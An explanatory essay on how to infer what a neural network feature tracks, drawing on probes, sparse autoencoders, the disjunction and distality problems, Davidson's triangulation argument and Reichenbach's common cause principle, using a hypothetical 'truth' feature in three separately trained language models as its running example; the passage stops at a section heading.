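# How to tell what a neural network feature tracks by comparing independent networks and probes

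## Features, probes and the question of what a feature tracks

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Training adjusts the weights using examples until the network does a job well, such as naming the animal in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. People can't tell how the network does the job just by reading the trained weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out, mostly by looking for parts of the network's internal activity that stand for something and working out how those parts lead to the output. They call such a part a feature. For example, their usual evidence that a feature stands for dogs is that it becomes active when a picture contains a dog.

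That evidence doesn't settle what the feature tracks. A picture of a dog usually also shows fur and a snout, and often grass and a lead, so a feature that responds to any of these would pass the same check most of the time. To say that a feature tracks dogs is to claim that it varies with the presence of dogs because of the dogs themselves, and would still do so in pictures without the things that usually appear with them. If one of those things can activate the feature in the dog's place, it is a proxy. Distinguishing what a feature tracks from its proxies is an old problem in the philosophy of mind, and it is now a practical one for people who study the internal workings of neural networks.

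### Activations, directions and probes

A neural network is made of layers of units, called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. In a layer of 4,000 neurons, one photograph or sentence produces 4,000 activations, which form a vector, or a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, such as some amount of the first minus some amount of the second. The direction's activation is how far the vector extends along it.

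Directions matter because single neurons proved poor candidates for features. As Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recount in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, early work on image classifiers suggested that individual neurons encode attributes such as *red* or *vertical edge*. In larger networks, neurons seemed to match attributes less neatly. Many researchers now suspect that networks store attributes in superposition, along many almost perpendicular directions that share the same neurons.

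One way to look for a direction is with a probe, a small model that learns to predict a property from a network's activations while the network itself stays fixed. A researcher collects inputs with known labels, for instance true and false statements, records the activations on each, and fits a formula. For a linear probe it is

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the vector of activations at the chosen layer. The vector w has the same length as h and holds the probe's weights, which define a direction. The constant b shifts the point at which the probe's prediction changes. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the input has the property.

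A probe with high accuracy shows that the network contains information about the label in a form that a weighted sum can read. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out that linear decoding makes assumptions about which information matters and which format the rest of the system could use. High accuracy does not show that the network uses the information, or that w follows the labelled property, because w could instead follow something else that correlated with the label in the researcher's data.

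Probes also need labels, so they find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs none. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few components chosen from a large learned set:

z = ReLU(E h + a)

ĥ = D z + c

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first line is the encoder. The matrix E has one row for each of the m components, and the constant vector a sets how strong a match must be before a component is active. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result z is the sparse code, a list of m numbers, nearly all of them zero on any one input. The second line is the decoder. Each column of the matrix D is a direction in activation space, c is a constant vector, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training minimises the loss, whose first term penalises poor reconstruction and whose second penalises using many components at once. The constant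 λ sets how much accuracy to trade for sparsity. The learned set of components is the dictionary, and one component, together with its activation on each input, is a latent.

What activates a latent depends partly on the network and partly on the autoencoder's training loss. If a latent that is active on cats is also active on raccoons, the network may confuse the two animals, or the autoencoder may have merged them even though the network distinguishes them. One dictionary alone is not enough to determine which.

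Training also involves chance, because the weights start from random values and the examples arrive in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Two runs that differ only in seed may perform equally well with quite different weights, and neuron 212 in one has no particular relation to neuron 212 in the other. Autoencoders and probes can also have their own seeds.

Finally, researchers intervene by changing an activation and observing the effects downstream. Ablation removes a feature's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Patching copies an activation from the network's run on one input into its run on another. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations during a run to shift the output in a chosen way.

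### Vehicle and content

Researchers use "feature" to mean both something inside a network and a property of its input, which causes confusion. In a 2024 post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) said that weights connect features to one another, which makes a feature something inside the network, but they also described neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are properties of dogs. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly used the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but also applied it to curve detectors, which are part of the network.

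Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, the internal item that does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a network, the vehicle might be a neuron or a direction, and the content might be a dog's head, a curve or a political party. Williams argues that confusing vehicle and content also confuses two research questions. Which layer holds the curve detectors is a question about vehicles, while whether a vision model represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things is a question about content. Researchers can answer the first question completely and correctly without answering the second.

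The simplest way to avoid using "feature" in two senses is to keep the word for the vehicle, the pattern inside the network, and to call the content its referent, meaning the property or thing the feature stands for, if any. A feature found by a probe may have no referent, because a probe will return a direction for almost any labelling that the activations can predict, whether or not that direction stands for something in the network's own workings.

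### A horse, or a cow at night

Suppose a feature in an image network is active on pictures of horses and on some pictures of cows at night. We could describe it as a horse detector that mistakenly activates on cows in the dark, or as a detector of "horse or cow at night" that makes no mistakes. Both descriptions fit every recorded activation.

The example has a long history in philosophy, and the philosopher Steve Petersen and the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth brought it to interpretability in a dialogue, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*. Petersen explains that philosophers who wanted a purely physical account of thought started with the same idea that interpretability researchers tend to start with, that a state represents whatever it has the right sort of statistical or causal connection with. Fred Dretske was the best-known defender of this approach, which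 had trouble explaining how a representation could be wrong. According to Wentworth, a researcher who looks for a direction in a network that is active if and only if horses are present will either miss a true horse feature that is sometimes wrong, or find it and conclude that it stands for a jumble of unrelated things.

Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its usual name, the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with dogs and foxes. If a distant fox also triggers the state that supposedly means *dog*, the state could mean *dog* and be false of the fox, or it could equally well mean *dog or fox* and be true of it. A causal theory needs a principled reason to choose the first interpretation.

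The referent can also be uncertain because a chain of causes connects the horse to the activation: the animal, the light it reflects, the pattern of pixels, and the activity of earlier layers. The feature depends on every link and could be about any of them. Philosophers call this the distality problem because the candidates differ in how far back they lie in the chain. Remedies that help with the disjunction problem don't solve this one. Good lighting keeps a cow from being mistaken for a horse, but a well-lit horse still reaches the network only through its pixels. Baker and colleagues give an example from the brain, where textbooks describe certain cells in the primary visual cortex as edge detectors. Judging by correlation alone, such a cell could just as well represent the boundary between two objects or a small piece of texture.

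Correlation alone cannot identify a feature's errors, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 pictures, 100 show horses, 20 show cows at night and 880 show other things. A feature is active on all the horses and night cows and on nothing else. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The feature's activity shares about 0.39 bits with the presence of a horse and about 0.53 bits with the presence of a horse or a cow at night, the most it could share with any property. A rule that gives each feature the referent it shares most information with would therefore pick the disjunction "horse or cow at night", so activity on night cows would not count as an error. Any new exception would be added to the disjunction in the same way.

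Some rules built on probabilities can allow for error. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, examined eight basic theories on which probabilities and causal relations alone settle the content of a perceptual belief, along with 240 combinations of them. Some of these cope with the disjunction problem. One of the eight assigns a state the content that makes the state most probable. If the feature were instead active on 95 of the 100 horses and 6 of the 20 night cows, its probability of being active would be 95% given a horse, 30% given a cow at night and 84% given one or the other. The theory would then assign it the content "horse" and correctly count its activations on the six cows as errors.

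Now suppose that a horse-like outline in the pixels sets the feature off, and that exactly those 101 pictures contain the outline. The feature is then active 100% of the time when the outline is present. By the same rule, the feature now tracks the outline rather than the horse, because the outline screens off the horse. This means that once it is settled whether the outline is there, the horse makes no further difference to the activation. The six cows are no longer errors, since they do have the outline. Roche and Sober found that some of their theories solve the distance problem, but that none of the 248 solves both problems. Their result covers the theories they list, not every possible rule, but it is a good reason not to expect a cleverer correlation to solve both.

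Petersen gives the standard philosophical account of what an internal state represents, which appeals to the state's function. Evolution selected hearts for pumping blood, so a heart that stops is malfunctioning. Similarly, a brain state whose function is to represent horses malfunctions when a cow sets it off. Wentworth applies this idea to networks, suggesting that a feature represents what training optimised it to detect, even where the optimisation was imperfect. He does not necessarily think this is the right way to tackle the problem. Another account looks at what the feature causes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) requires that an internal item be able to misrepresent, and considers a network that almost perfectly carries out a computation that involves comparing two shapes. When the network goes wrong, it is natural to say that some part of it misrepresents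 two different shapes as the same, and that this helps to explain the wrong label.

A commenter on the dialogue takes this argument further and rejects the appeal to training. On the commenter's view, a detector errs only when it leads to bad predictions. If the feature is active and the observer expects a flashlight to reveal brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, the feature means "horse or cow at night". But if the observer confidently expects a horse and the flashlight reveals a cow, there was a mistake. This view has the advantage of being testable, since a researcher can intervene on a feature and see which predictions change. It also defines error relative to what the system predicts, which for a language model is text. Petersen notes the awkward result that a model writing that the earth is flat may be predicting the next words very well. On this view, a feature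 that helped it do so would be making no error, even though the sentence is false.

### Three networks and a feature for truth

This difficulty is greatest for truth. Suppose three language models, trained separately from different seeds, each have a feature that is active on true statements and inactive on false ones. This is plausible, because researchers have trained probes that read the truth of a statement from a model's activations. Suppose also that people assert true statements more often than false ones. Each feature may then track truth, or it may track only how often people assert a statement. The two hypotheses make nearly the same predictions on ordinary test statements. Only statements that are true but rarely asserted, or false but often asserted, can distinguish them.

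| Statement | True | Often asserted | If the feature tracks truth | If it tracks assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | yes | yes | active | active |
| People use only a tenth of their brains | no | yes | quiet | active |
| 4,817 + 2,956 = 7,773 | yes | no | active | quiet |
| Paris is the capital of Peru | no | no | quiet | quiet |

A test set containing only the first and last kinds of statement cannot distinguish the hypotheses, however large it is. Statements like the brain myth and the sum can distinguish them, and a decorrelated test set includes enough of these that truth and frequency are no longer correlated. Even a decorrelated set rules out only the proxies its makers thought of, so a feature that passed could still be tracking something else, such as confident phrasing.

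Both of the older problems arise here. The popular myth plays the same role as the cow at night. The feature may detect truth and misclassify the myth, or it may correctly detect "true, or false and widely repeated". The distance problem is present because a fact affects the feature through the training text. The fact leads people to write it down, their writing enters the training data, and the data shape the weights that later respond to the sentence. How often people assert the sentence is part of that causal chain, and it is closer to the feature than the fact is.

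Agreement among three networks does not settle whether a feature tracks truth, because models trained on much the same text will have had the same myths in their training data about equally often. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue against a broader version of this inference, the claim that big models develop similar internal structure because they are all converging on one underlying reality. They argue that similarity between models is only a correlation, and that it fits the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets arrive at similar useful structures.

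Triangulation is a way to infer what a feature tracks by looking for the common cause of agreement between networks and probes. The idea has roots in Donald Davidson's argument that it takes two observers to fix what a thought is about. If the networks and probes differ enough that a shared proxy is unlikely, or if they still agree on inputs where the known proxies differ from the truth, then whatever they all respond to is the better candidate for what the feature tracks.

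## Davidson's argument that two observers fix what a thought is about

Donald Davidson (1917–2003) was an American philosopher who worked on language, action and the mind. He discussed triangulation in many papers but, as James points out, never devoted one to it. It first appears in the last paragraph of "Rational Animals" (1982), as an analogy for how anyone gets the idea of an objective world. In "Epistemology Externalized" and "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (both 1991) and "The Second Person" (1992), Davidson develops it into an argument about what determines which thing a thought is about. He reprinted all four papers in the collection *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*. Interpretability researchers borrow from the later argument, which reuses the image from the earlier analogy.

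### Two points of view on a distant object

A surveyor at a single spot can measure the direction of a distant tower but not how far away it is. She can find the distance by taking a second bearing from somewhere else. If the two spots are b metres apart, and her lines of sight make angles α and β with the line joining them, the tower's distance from that line is

d = b · sin α · sin β / sin(α + β)

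If the baseline is 100 metres long and the angle to the tower is 80° at each end, the tower is about 284 metres from the baseline. Either angle alone would fit a tower at any distance.

*Triangulation Triangulated* (Kirk Ludwig, 2011) quotes the passage in which Davidson imagined himself bolted to the earth. He could still deal successfully with the things around him, but without a second position to view them from, the question of how far away they were would have no content for him. Davidson thought that our sense of an objective world also needs two positions, occupied by two creatures who are each in contact with the same object, with language as the baseline between them.

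Davidson used the analogy in an argument that only creatures with language can think. He held that all thoughts depend on a background of beliefs, that having a belief requires the concept of belief, and that having that concept requires language. He offered the analogy in support of the last claim. Someone who thinks there is a coin in his pocket, and is surprised to find the pocket empty, understands the difference between what he believed and what was in his pocket. Anyone who talks with other people constantly uses this distinction, because a strange remark often makes better sense if the speaker is mistaken than if her words have an unusual meaning. So language is enough to give the concept of error a use. Davidson's argument also requires that language be necessary for the concept, and he supported this with the analogy but did not prove it.

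Ludwig objects that one person can supply both points of view. A walker sees what she takes to be a man on a hillside, and two minutes later, from closer, she sees a small withered tree in the same place. Men don't turn into trees, so she has to give up one of her beliefs. She now has a use for the idea of error without having spoken to anyone. People also recognise errors in creatures that have no language, such as a dog that barks at the wrong tree.

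The objection is convincing, and it applies to neural networks. A researcher can show one network the same horse from near and far, or by day and by night, and so get some of what a second observer would provide.

### The cow and the table

Davidson's later argument starts from the idea that the content of a basic thought depends on what has typically caused thoughts like it. Cows have typically caused people to think "There's a cow", so the thought is about cows even when someone has it in an empty field. But the light from cows is also a typical cause of the thought, and so is whatever produced cows in the first place, which is the distance problem again.

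Davidson saw a further ambiguity within each link of the chain. A person who says "table" might be responding to the table, its colour, its surface or its material. The philosopher Claudine Verheggen calls this the aspect problem in Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017).

Suppose a child is learning the word "table" from an adult. Both react to the table, and each notices the other's reaction. Different light reaches the child's eyes and the adult's, so the two causal chains are separate near the observers. The chains meet farther back, at the table, and Davidson holds that the child is responding to what lies at that meeting point. He argues that it takes two observers to locate it.

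Ludwig sets the argument out in eleven steps, which reduce to these:

1. What a creature is thinking about must depend on facts that do not already presuppose thought or meaning, such as how it behaves and what causes it to behave that way.
2. Those facts must make one common cause of its similar responses a better candidate than the others.
3. For a creature on its own, they do not. Many causes lie behind each kind of response, and there are many ways to sort its responses into kinds.
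4. When two creatures respond to each other and also respond in a similar way to something around them, the facts do pick out one cause, the one where the two chains meet.
5. Interaction of this kind is complex enough to justify attributing thoughts to the creatures only if it amounts to communication.
6. So a creature can have thoughts about its surroundings only if it is, or has been, in communication with another.
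7. A creature that cannot think about its surroundings cannot think at all. Thought therefore requires communication.

Davidson thought that without a second creature, there is no fact about what the first is responding to. In "The Second Person" he denied that the difficulty was one of verifying what a creature responds to, so he meant the second observer to be more than a means of finding out what someone has in mind.

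Finding where the two observers' causal chains meet settles how far along the chain the object of a thought lies, but not which aspect of that object the thought is about. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, describes Davidson as leaving the choice of aspect to John Stuart Mill's methods of comparison, which identify what is present whenever the response occurs and absent whenever it does not. Researchers who build decorrelated test sets use the same logic. That logic alone does not rule out disjunctions such as "horse or cow at night".

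### Two people watching the news

Ludwig mainly objects to the fourth step. He imagines two people watching the television news who make the same exclamation at the same moment. The causal chains that lead to their responses meet at the screen, but they extend back through the signal and the studio to the events in the report. Each of these is a common cause of the exclamations, so adding a second viewer doesn't single out one of them as what the viewers' thoughts are about.

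Davidson elsewhere suggested choosing the nearest cause that the two observers share. Ludwig replies in his 2020 paper that this would pick out the light just in front of the screen, which is not generally what the viewers have in mind. Repetition doesn't help either, because if the couple watch the news every evening, all the links in the causal chains leading to their similar responses recur equally regularly.

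Television's causal chain is easy to follow because people built it, but Ludwig thinks ordinary perception works the same way. Two people who see a cow are also both affected by whatever caused cows to exist. He generalizes the point using the past light cone of an event, the region of space and time containing everything that could have influenced the event without travelling faster than light. Many causal chains run through that region, and which one looks like "the" chain depends on what we treat as background.

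The analogy with surveying fails here because two lines of sight cross at one point and separate again, whereas two causal chains, traced back from the observers, meet and can then continue together. A second observer eliminates only the causes between the meeting point and each observer, such as the activity in one observer's eye, because the other observer doesn't share them. Any causes farther back are common to both observers, so they remain candidates for what the thought is about.

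Even if we had settled on a stage in the causal chain, we could still describe the kind of cause in many ways. Two people who both call out "horse" at horses and at cows in the dark are responding alike to the disjunctive kind "horse or cow at night". If they made different mistakes, only horses would make both of them call out, and "horse" would seem the better description. But their responses would also fit "horse, or purple animal with stripes", as long as neither person had met such an animal. Ludwig argues that the facts allowed by the first premise give us no reason to prefer the kinds that seem natural to us. Davidson raised this objection about the solitary creature, and it applies equally to a pair.

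The same freedom applies to the responses. Davidson's argument needs the two observers to respond in the same way, but any two reactions are alike in some respects and different in others. If an adult says "table" and a child says "taybo" and bangs on the table, their sounds are similar but their movements differ. Someone has to decide which similarity matters. Researchers who compare networks have to make this decision at the start, because whether a feature in one network matches a feature in another depends on the similarity measure they choose.

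Davidson gave a sensible explanation of how people manage to interpret one another. We are built, partly through evolution, to find it natural to group cow appearances together and to group certain reactions to cows together. Ludwig agrees that interpretation works this way but denies that Davidson can rely on it. The first premise requires the content of thoughts to follow from facts that involve no psychology, and what an interpreter finds salient is a psychological fact. The explanation also assumes that the creature being interpreted finds the same things salient as the interpreter does. Ludwig calls this an empirical assumption, well supported for other human beings but not for every possible thinker. Some animals sort the world by smell, and a creature that detected magnetic fields might divide it up very differently.

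Davidson accepted that interpretation is never fully determinate, so he might have replied that some leftover ambiguity is harmless. Ludwig answers that if a pair can have thoughts despite this much ambiguity, so can one creature alone, and the argument for needing a second creature fails.

### Speakers who settle the matter themselves

The most developed defence of Davidson is Myers and Verheggen's 2016 book, *Donald Davidson's Triangulation Argument*, in which Verheggen wrote the part on language and thought. Sultanescu's *Introduction* (2020) to a discussion of the book in the journal *Dialogue* explains that most readers find two arguments in Davidson, one about how thoughts get their content and another about the concept of objectivity. Verheggen finds a single argument in which each part depends on the other.

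She begins with two kinds of triangulation that Davidson distinguished. Two lionesses hunting a gazelle watch it and each other, and adjust to what they see. This is primitive triangulation, which needs no language. Davidson thought it was enough to make the gazelle the thing they respond to, rather than something at the surface of the eye. Verheggen doesn't think this requires a second animal, because we can correctly describe a solitary animal as reacting to things around it, so she doesn't consider the distance problem a real problem.

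Verheggen agrees with Ludwig that observing more creatures won't solve the aspect problem. However many people seem to respond in the same way, an onlooker can describe their responses in any number of ways. Her solution is that the speakers themselves must determine which causes count as the same, which requires them to distinguish what seems the same from what is the same. She argues that a person who had always been alone could not draw this distinction, because whatever seemed right to that person would be right. Two speakers can disagree, and can settle the disagreement in a way that isn't up to either of them. In her example, two people who have been picking blackberries come to a bush with no berries. One says it is the same bush, now picked clean, and the other says they took a wrong turn. They have to work out together which of them is mistaken.

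In a 2020 reply, Ludwig asks what the second person adds. He imagines an exact physical copy of the reader, called Robin, who forms by a quantum accident on a desert island and so has no past. Robin gathers what look like blackberries, seems disappointed when she later finds the bush empty, makes noises that sound like English and lays out stones that look like the word HELP. Suppose that, besides the obvious interpretation, some bizarre one also fits everything she does or would do. A similarly bizarre interpretation should then fit Friday, a copy of the reader's best friend who appears on the far side of another Robin's island. Ludwig expects that if this Robin and Friday argue about a blackberry bush, the two bizarre interpretations will fit together as well as the two ordinary ones do, so the argument will remove no ambiguity. He also doubts that whatever seems right to a solitary person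 is right, since she can act on a bad decision and suffer for it.

Ludwig thinks Davidson could keep nearly everything he wanted by requiring only that a thinker be able to communicate, even if she never has. Montminy (2003) had already reached a similar conclusion in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, arguing that Davidson's reasons show at best that a thinker needs the capacity to triangulate.

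Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, objects that Ludwig compares the behaviour of one person with that of two as a detached observer would. She thinks that only people who already take part in conversation can give the account. A researcher who merely watched Robin and Friday, she adds, could not interpret them either. In her Argumenta paper she accepts that this makes the account circular, since it explains how words come to have meaning by describing people who already mean things by their words. She also accepts that it gives necessary conditions for meaning, not sufficient ones. But she denies that the circle is vicious, because the account still connects meaning with a particular kind of social exchange.

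Ludwig has the stronger case on the narrower question of whether adding an observer, described from outside, singles out one cause. The television example shows that it doesn't, and Verheggen does not really claim that it does. Whether her own version succeeds for human speakers is harder to decide, because it depends on whether a circular explanation of meaning can be a good one. But her defence has a serious drawback for someone who wants to know what a network feature tracks, because it relies on observers with a language and an understanding of error to single out the cause.

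### What carries over to networks

The three language models that each have a feature active on true statements differ from Davidson's observers in two important ways. The models were trained separately, so nothing that happens in one affects the others. They also never have to resolve a disagreement with one another. In Verheggen's terms, they are three solitary creatures studied by the same person.

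Comparisons between networks also tend to lack the separate viewpoints in Davidson's example. The child and the adult see the table from different places, so different light reaches each of them, and their agreement can pick out the table rather than the light. Researchers usually give every network the same file. When two image networks respond to the same picture of a horse, the causal chains behind their responses, traced backward, meet at the pixels before they reach the horse. Giving each network a photograph of the same horse from a different angle would be closer to Davidson's arrangement, as would giving one network a photograph and the other a written description.

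*AI in society* (2022) tries to apply Davidson to machines while keeping his requirement of mutual response. It proposes "convergent cause" as the central concept for teams of people and machines. Causes converge when each member of a team responds both to an object and to the other member's response to it. A machine that responds to the object and to the person without relating the two is still solitary in Verheggen's sense.

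The concept allows degrees, so a machine can approach the human case without anyone having to decide whether it is truly intelligent. The paper proposes to measure how close a machine comes partly by how far people presume an intention behind what it does, and says that the theory depends on experiments not yet done. One weakness of this measure is that people readily describe a robot vacuum cleaner, the paper's opening example, as "looking" for dirt, which may reveal more about them than about the machine. The proposal also concerns how machines behave in social interactions and leaves open what any feature inside them tracks.

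Davidson's conclusion is a claim about what content consists in. He holds that a creature's thoughts are about cows partly because it has triangulated with someone else, on cows or on other things, and that without any such history there would be no fact about what its thoughts were about. If the same were true of features, a lone network's feature would track nothing in particular until somebody trained a second network, even though nothing in the first had changed. Davidson had no reason to accept this strange result, since he was writing about beliefs and concepts, and a feature can vary with horses because of the horses even if the network lacks the concept of a horse.

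A more modest claim is that agreement is evidence about content. On this evidential reading, each feature already tracks something because of its own network's training and inner workings, and comparing networks helps us find out what. Interpretability needs only this claim, which is also easier to state precisely. Agreement supports one hypothesis over another to the extent that the agreement would be more probable if the first were true.

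The three truth features could agree on "Paris is the capital of France" because it is true or because it is often asserted, so their agreement doesn't favour either explanation. Agreement on a correct but rarely written sum would be evidence that they track truth.

Ludwig's objections remain relevant under this reading, but as sources of uncertainty that a researcher can try to reduce. A researcher could test whether the two viewers are responding to events or to broadcasts by showing them a convincing report of something that never happened. If they exclaimed as usual, the event would not be necessary for their response. The myth about the brain provides the same kind of test for the truth feature.

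Some contrived disjunctive hypothesis will still fit any finite set of tests. Davidson needed the facts to exclude all such hypotheses without help from human psychology, whereas a researcher can start with a short list of plausible candidates and explain why they are on it. The researcher can also use human categories such as "horse" and "true", which Davidson's first premise ruled out. But Ludwig's warning about other species applies even more strongly to networks. The idea that a network sorts its inputs as we do is itself a hypothesis, and several networks could agree with one another while dividing the world in a way that no person would think to test.

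The two readings differ most sharply over contact between the observers. Davidson's observers must respond to each other, and on his view they would have no thoughts if they didn't. But agreement is stronger evidence when the parties have had no contact, just as a court gives less weight to a witness who has already heard the other witness speak. If a second network had learned by copying the first one's outputs, we should expect their features to agree whatever the first one tracked. Keeping the networks apart rules out copying, but they could still agree because they learned the same myths from their shared training text.

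## Content as the common cause of correlated responses

When two networks have had no contact but their features agree more often than chance would produce, something that influences both networks ought to explain the agreement. The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach turned this everyday inference into a principle about probabilities in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. The common cause often lies nearer to the networks than the thing we would like their features to stand for, so we can't simply assume that the features are about their common cause.

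### Screening off

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) states the principle for two events, A and B, that occur together more often than they would if they were independent:

Pr(A and B) > Pr(A) × Pr(B)

If neither event causes the other, then according to Reichenbach they have an earlier common cause, C, that makes each of them more probable and satisfies

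Pr(A and B given C) = Pr(A given C) × Pr(B given C)

The same equation must hold when C is absent. C then screens off A from B, which means that someone who already knows whether C happened learns nothing more about B from A.

Reichenbach's example was a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill after tainted food and a 10% chance otherwise. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 3% of nights, but both are ill on about 7%. On tainted nights, both are ill 64% of the time, which is 0.8 × 0.8, so the food accounts for the whole correlation.

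On a night when both actors are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is only 88%. The principle explains a pattern over many nights, but on any one night both actors may be ill by coincidence. Similarly, two truth features could generally agree because of a common cause and still agree on a particular statement by coincidence.

Some correlations in a sample have no common cause. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so high values occur in the same years, though neither affects the other and nothing need be driving both. It would be a mistake to treat successive years as independent samples. A researcher who records activations at successive words of one long document could make the same mistake, since any two features that grow stronger as a text goes on will be correlated.

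### Separate routes and a shared proxy

Call the supposed referent T, for instance the truth of a statement, and let A and B be the events that a feature in one network and a feature in another are active. T could lead to both activations in two ways:

Separate routes: A ← I₁ ← T → I₂ → B

Shared proxy: T → P, with P → A and P → B

With separate routes, each network has its own intermediary. For example, if one language model learned only from newspapers and the other only from laboratory records, I₁ could be how common a statement is in the newspapers and I₂ how common it is in the records. With a shared proxy, both features respond to the same intermediary, such as how common the statement is in web text that both models learned from.

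An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Half of the test statements are true. In any given body of text, 90% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones are often asserted. A feature is active on 90% of the statements often asserted in its training text and on 10% of the rest. With separate routes, a true statement often asserted in the newspapers is no more or less likely than other true statements to be often asserted in the laboratory records, and the same holds for false statements.

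| | Separate routes | Shared proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both features active, all statements | 35% | 41% |
| Each feature active, true statements | 82% | 82% |
| Both features active, true statements | 67% | 73% |
| Both active if independent, true statements | 67% | 67% |

Either feature alone looks the same in both cases. T screens off the features from each other when they have separate routes, but not when they share a proxy, because some true statements are often asserted in the web text and others seldom are, and both features respond to that difference. P does screen off features that share the proxy. Among statements often asserted in the web text, both features are active 81% of the time, which is 0.9 × 0.9. T would screen them off as well as P does only in special cases, such as when truth determined exactly how common a statement was.

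Screening off can't identify a common cause by itself. With separate routes, I₁ also screens off the two features from each other, although it has no influence on B. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a causal chain through a variable and a fork starting from it can imply the same pattern of independence. So we need to know beforehand which variables influence both features. Of those, the one that screens off the features will generally be the nearest to them. Davidson wanted the common cause to be the table or the cow, and it will be unless something nearer, such as a shared proxy, influences both observers.

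An input that both networks receive is an even nearer common cause. Since the weights are fixed after training, the input determines both activations and so screens them off from each other completely. But the researcher wants to know which property of the input matters, and this doesn't identify it. If a many-valued cause screens off two effects, a coarser version of it usually won't, and "often asserted" and "true" are coarse descriptions that each cover many inputs.

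Suppose two features respond only to how often people assert a statement, and a researcher divides the statements into common and rare to test this. The features will still be correlated among the common statements, because some of those are far more common than others. The researcher could easily mistake the remaining correlation for a sign that the features also respond to truth. *Screening-Off and Causal Incompleteness* (2013) shows more generally that screening off may fail when the description of the causes is incomplete. So a suspected proxy that fails to screen off two features may still explain most of their correlation.

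### Why probabilities favour the nearer cause

One might accept that P is the nearest shared cause and still hope that some other statistic would single out T. Roche and Sober, whose 248 theories all failed to solve the disjunction and distance problems together, give an equation that shows why the hope is usually vain. When P screens off T from the activation A,

Pr(A given T) − Pr(A) = k × [Pr(A given P) − Pr(A)]

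k = [Pr(P given T) − Pr(P)] / [1 − Pr(P)]

The factor k is below 1 unless P is certain given T. In the example, k is 0.8. The proxy raises the probability of activation from 50% to 90%, and truth raises it only to 82%. So if a feature stands for whatever most raises its probability of being active, it stands for the proxy. Roche and Sober find that the nearer cause is also the content under the theories they build from the ordinary correlation coefficient and from mutual information.

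The result can change if we ask which candidate is most probable given that the state is active. In one of Roche and Sober's cases, the middle link of a causal chain has a probability of 68%, against 63% for the nearer cause and 64% for the more distant one. An anonymous reviewer of their paper suggested that this might happen in perception if a dog produces a different pattern on the retina each time, because "dog" is then more probable than any one of the patterns. Separate routes to two networks help for the same reason. Roche and Sober reply that we can join the patterns into one long disjunction, which may be as probable as the dog. The rule also can't rank "dog" above "dog or fox", because "dog or fox" can never be less probable than "dog".

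They found one measure outside the 248 that handles both problems, by comparing the squares of the probabilities. They call it strange-looking, and it fails once dogs and foxes each make the state more probable, as both would in any realistic example.

### Learning periods and lawful connections

Most philosophers who tried to explain content by its causes added a further condition to the probabilities. For Dretske, a state carries the information that there is a dog only if, under suitable background conditions, the probability of a dog given the state is 1. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, he tied a state's content to the information it carries at the end of a learning period, so if a fox triggers the state afterwards, the state misrepresents the fox as a dog. He answered the distance problem by arguing that perception recognises an object through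 many different patterns of stimulation, so the state carries information about the object and not about any one pattern.

Fodor objected that a fox would have triggered the state during the learning period too, if one had come by, so even then the state carried only the information that there was a dog or a fox. A child's learning also has no clear end. The truth feature would fail Dretske's test from the start, even though a network's training does have a clear end, because the training text always contained the myth about the brain and the feature's activity never guaranteed that a statement was true.

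Fodor proposed asymmetric dependence in 1987 and refined it in 1990. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate it with a zebra. Zebras cause thoughts of zebras, and so do mules painted to look like zebras. The painted mules cause these thoughts only because zebras do, but zebras would still cause them if painted mules did not. The thoughts are therefore about zebras, and those caused by painted mules are mistaken.

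This deals with the disjunction problem, but the distance problem returns. Zebras cause the thought by looking striped. If the striped look stopped causing the thought, zebras would stop causing it too, yet the look could still cause the thought in a world without zebras. By Fodor's rule, the thought seems to be about the look. Fodor answered that zebras can cause the thought through endlessly many looks and sounds, or through a remark in conversation, so the connection between zebras and the thought does not depend on any one of them.

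That answer depends on the feature responding to truth through a variety of routes, and a network may have few. If the truth feature responds to truth only through how often people assert a statement, then its connection with truth depends on its connection with assertion, but not the reverse. Under Fodor's rule, the feature then refers to assertion. A researcher could look for this dependence by retraining a copy of the network until one connection disappears and checking whether the other survives. The retraining might also change the feature in other ways, so the result would need careful interpretation.

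### The source of a correlation

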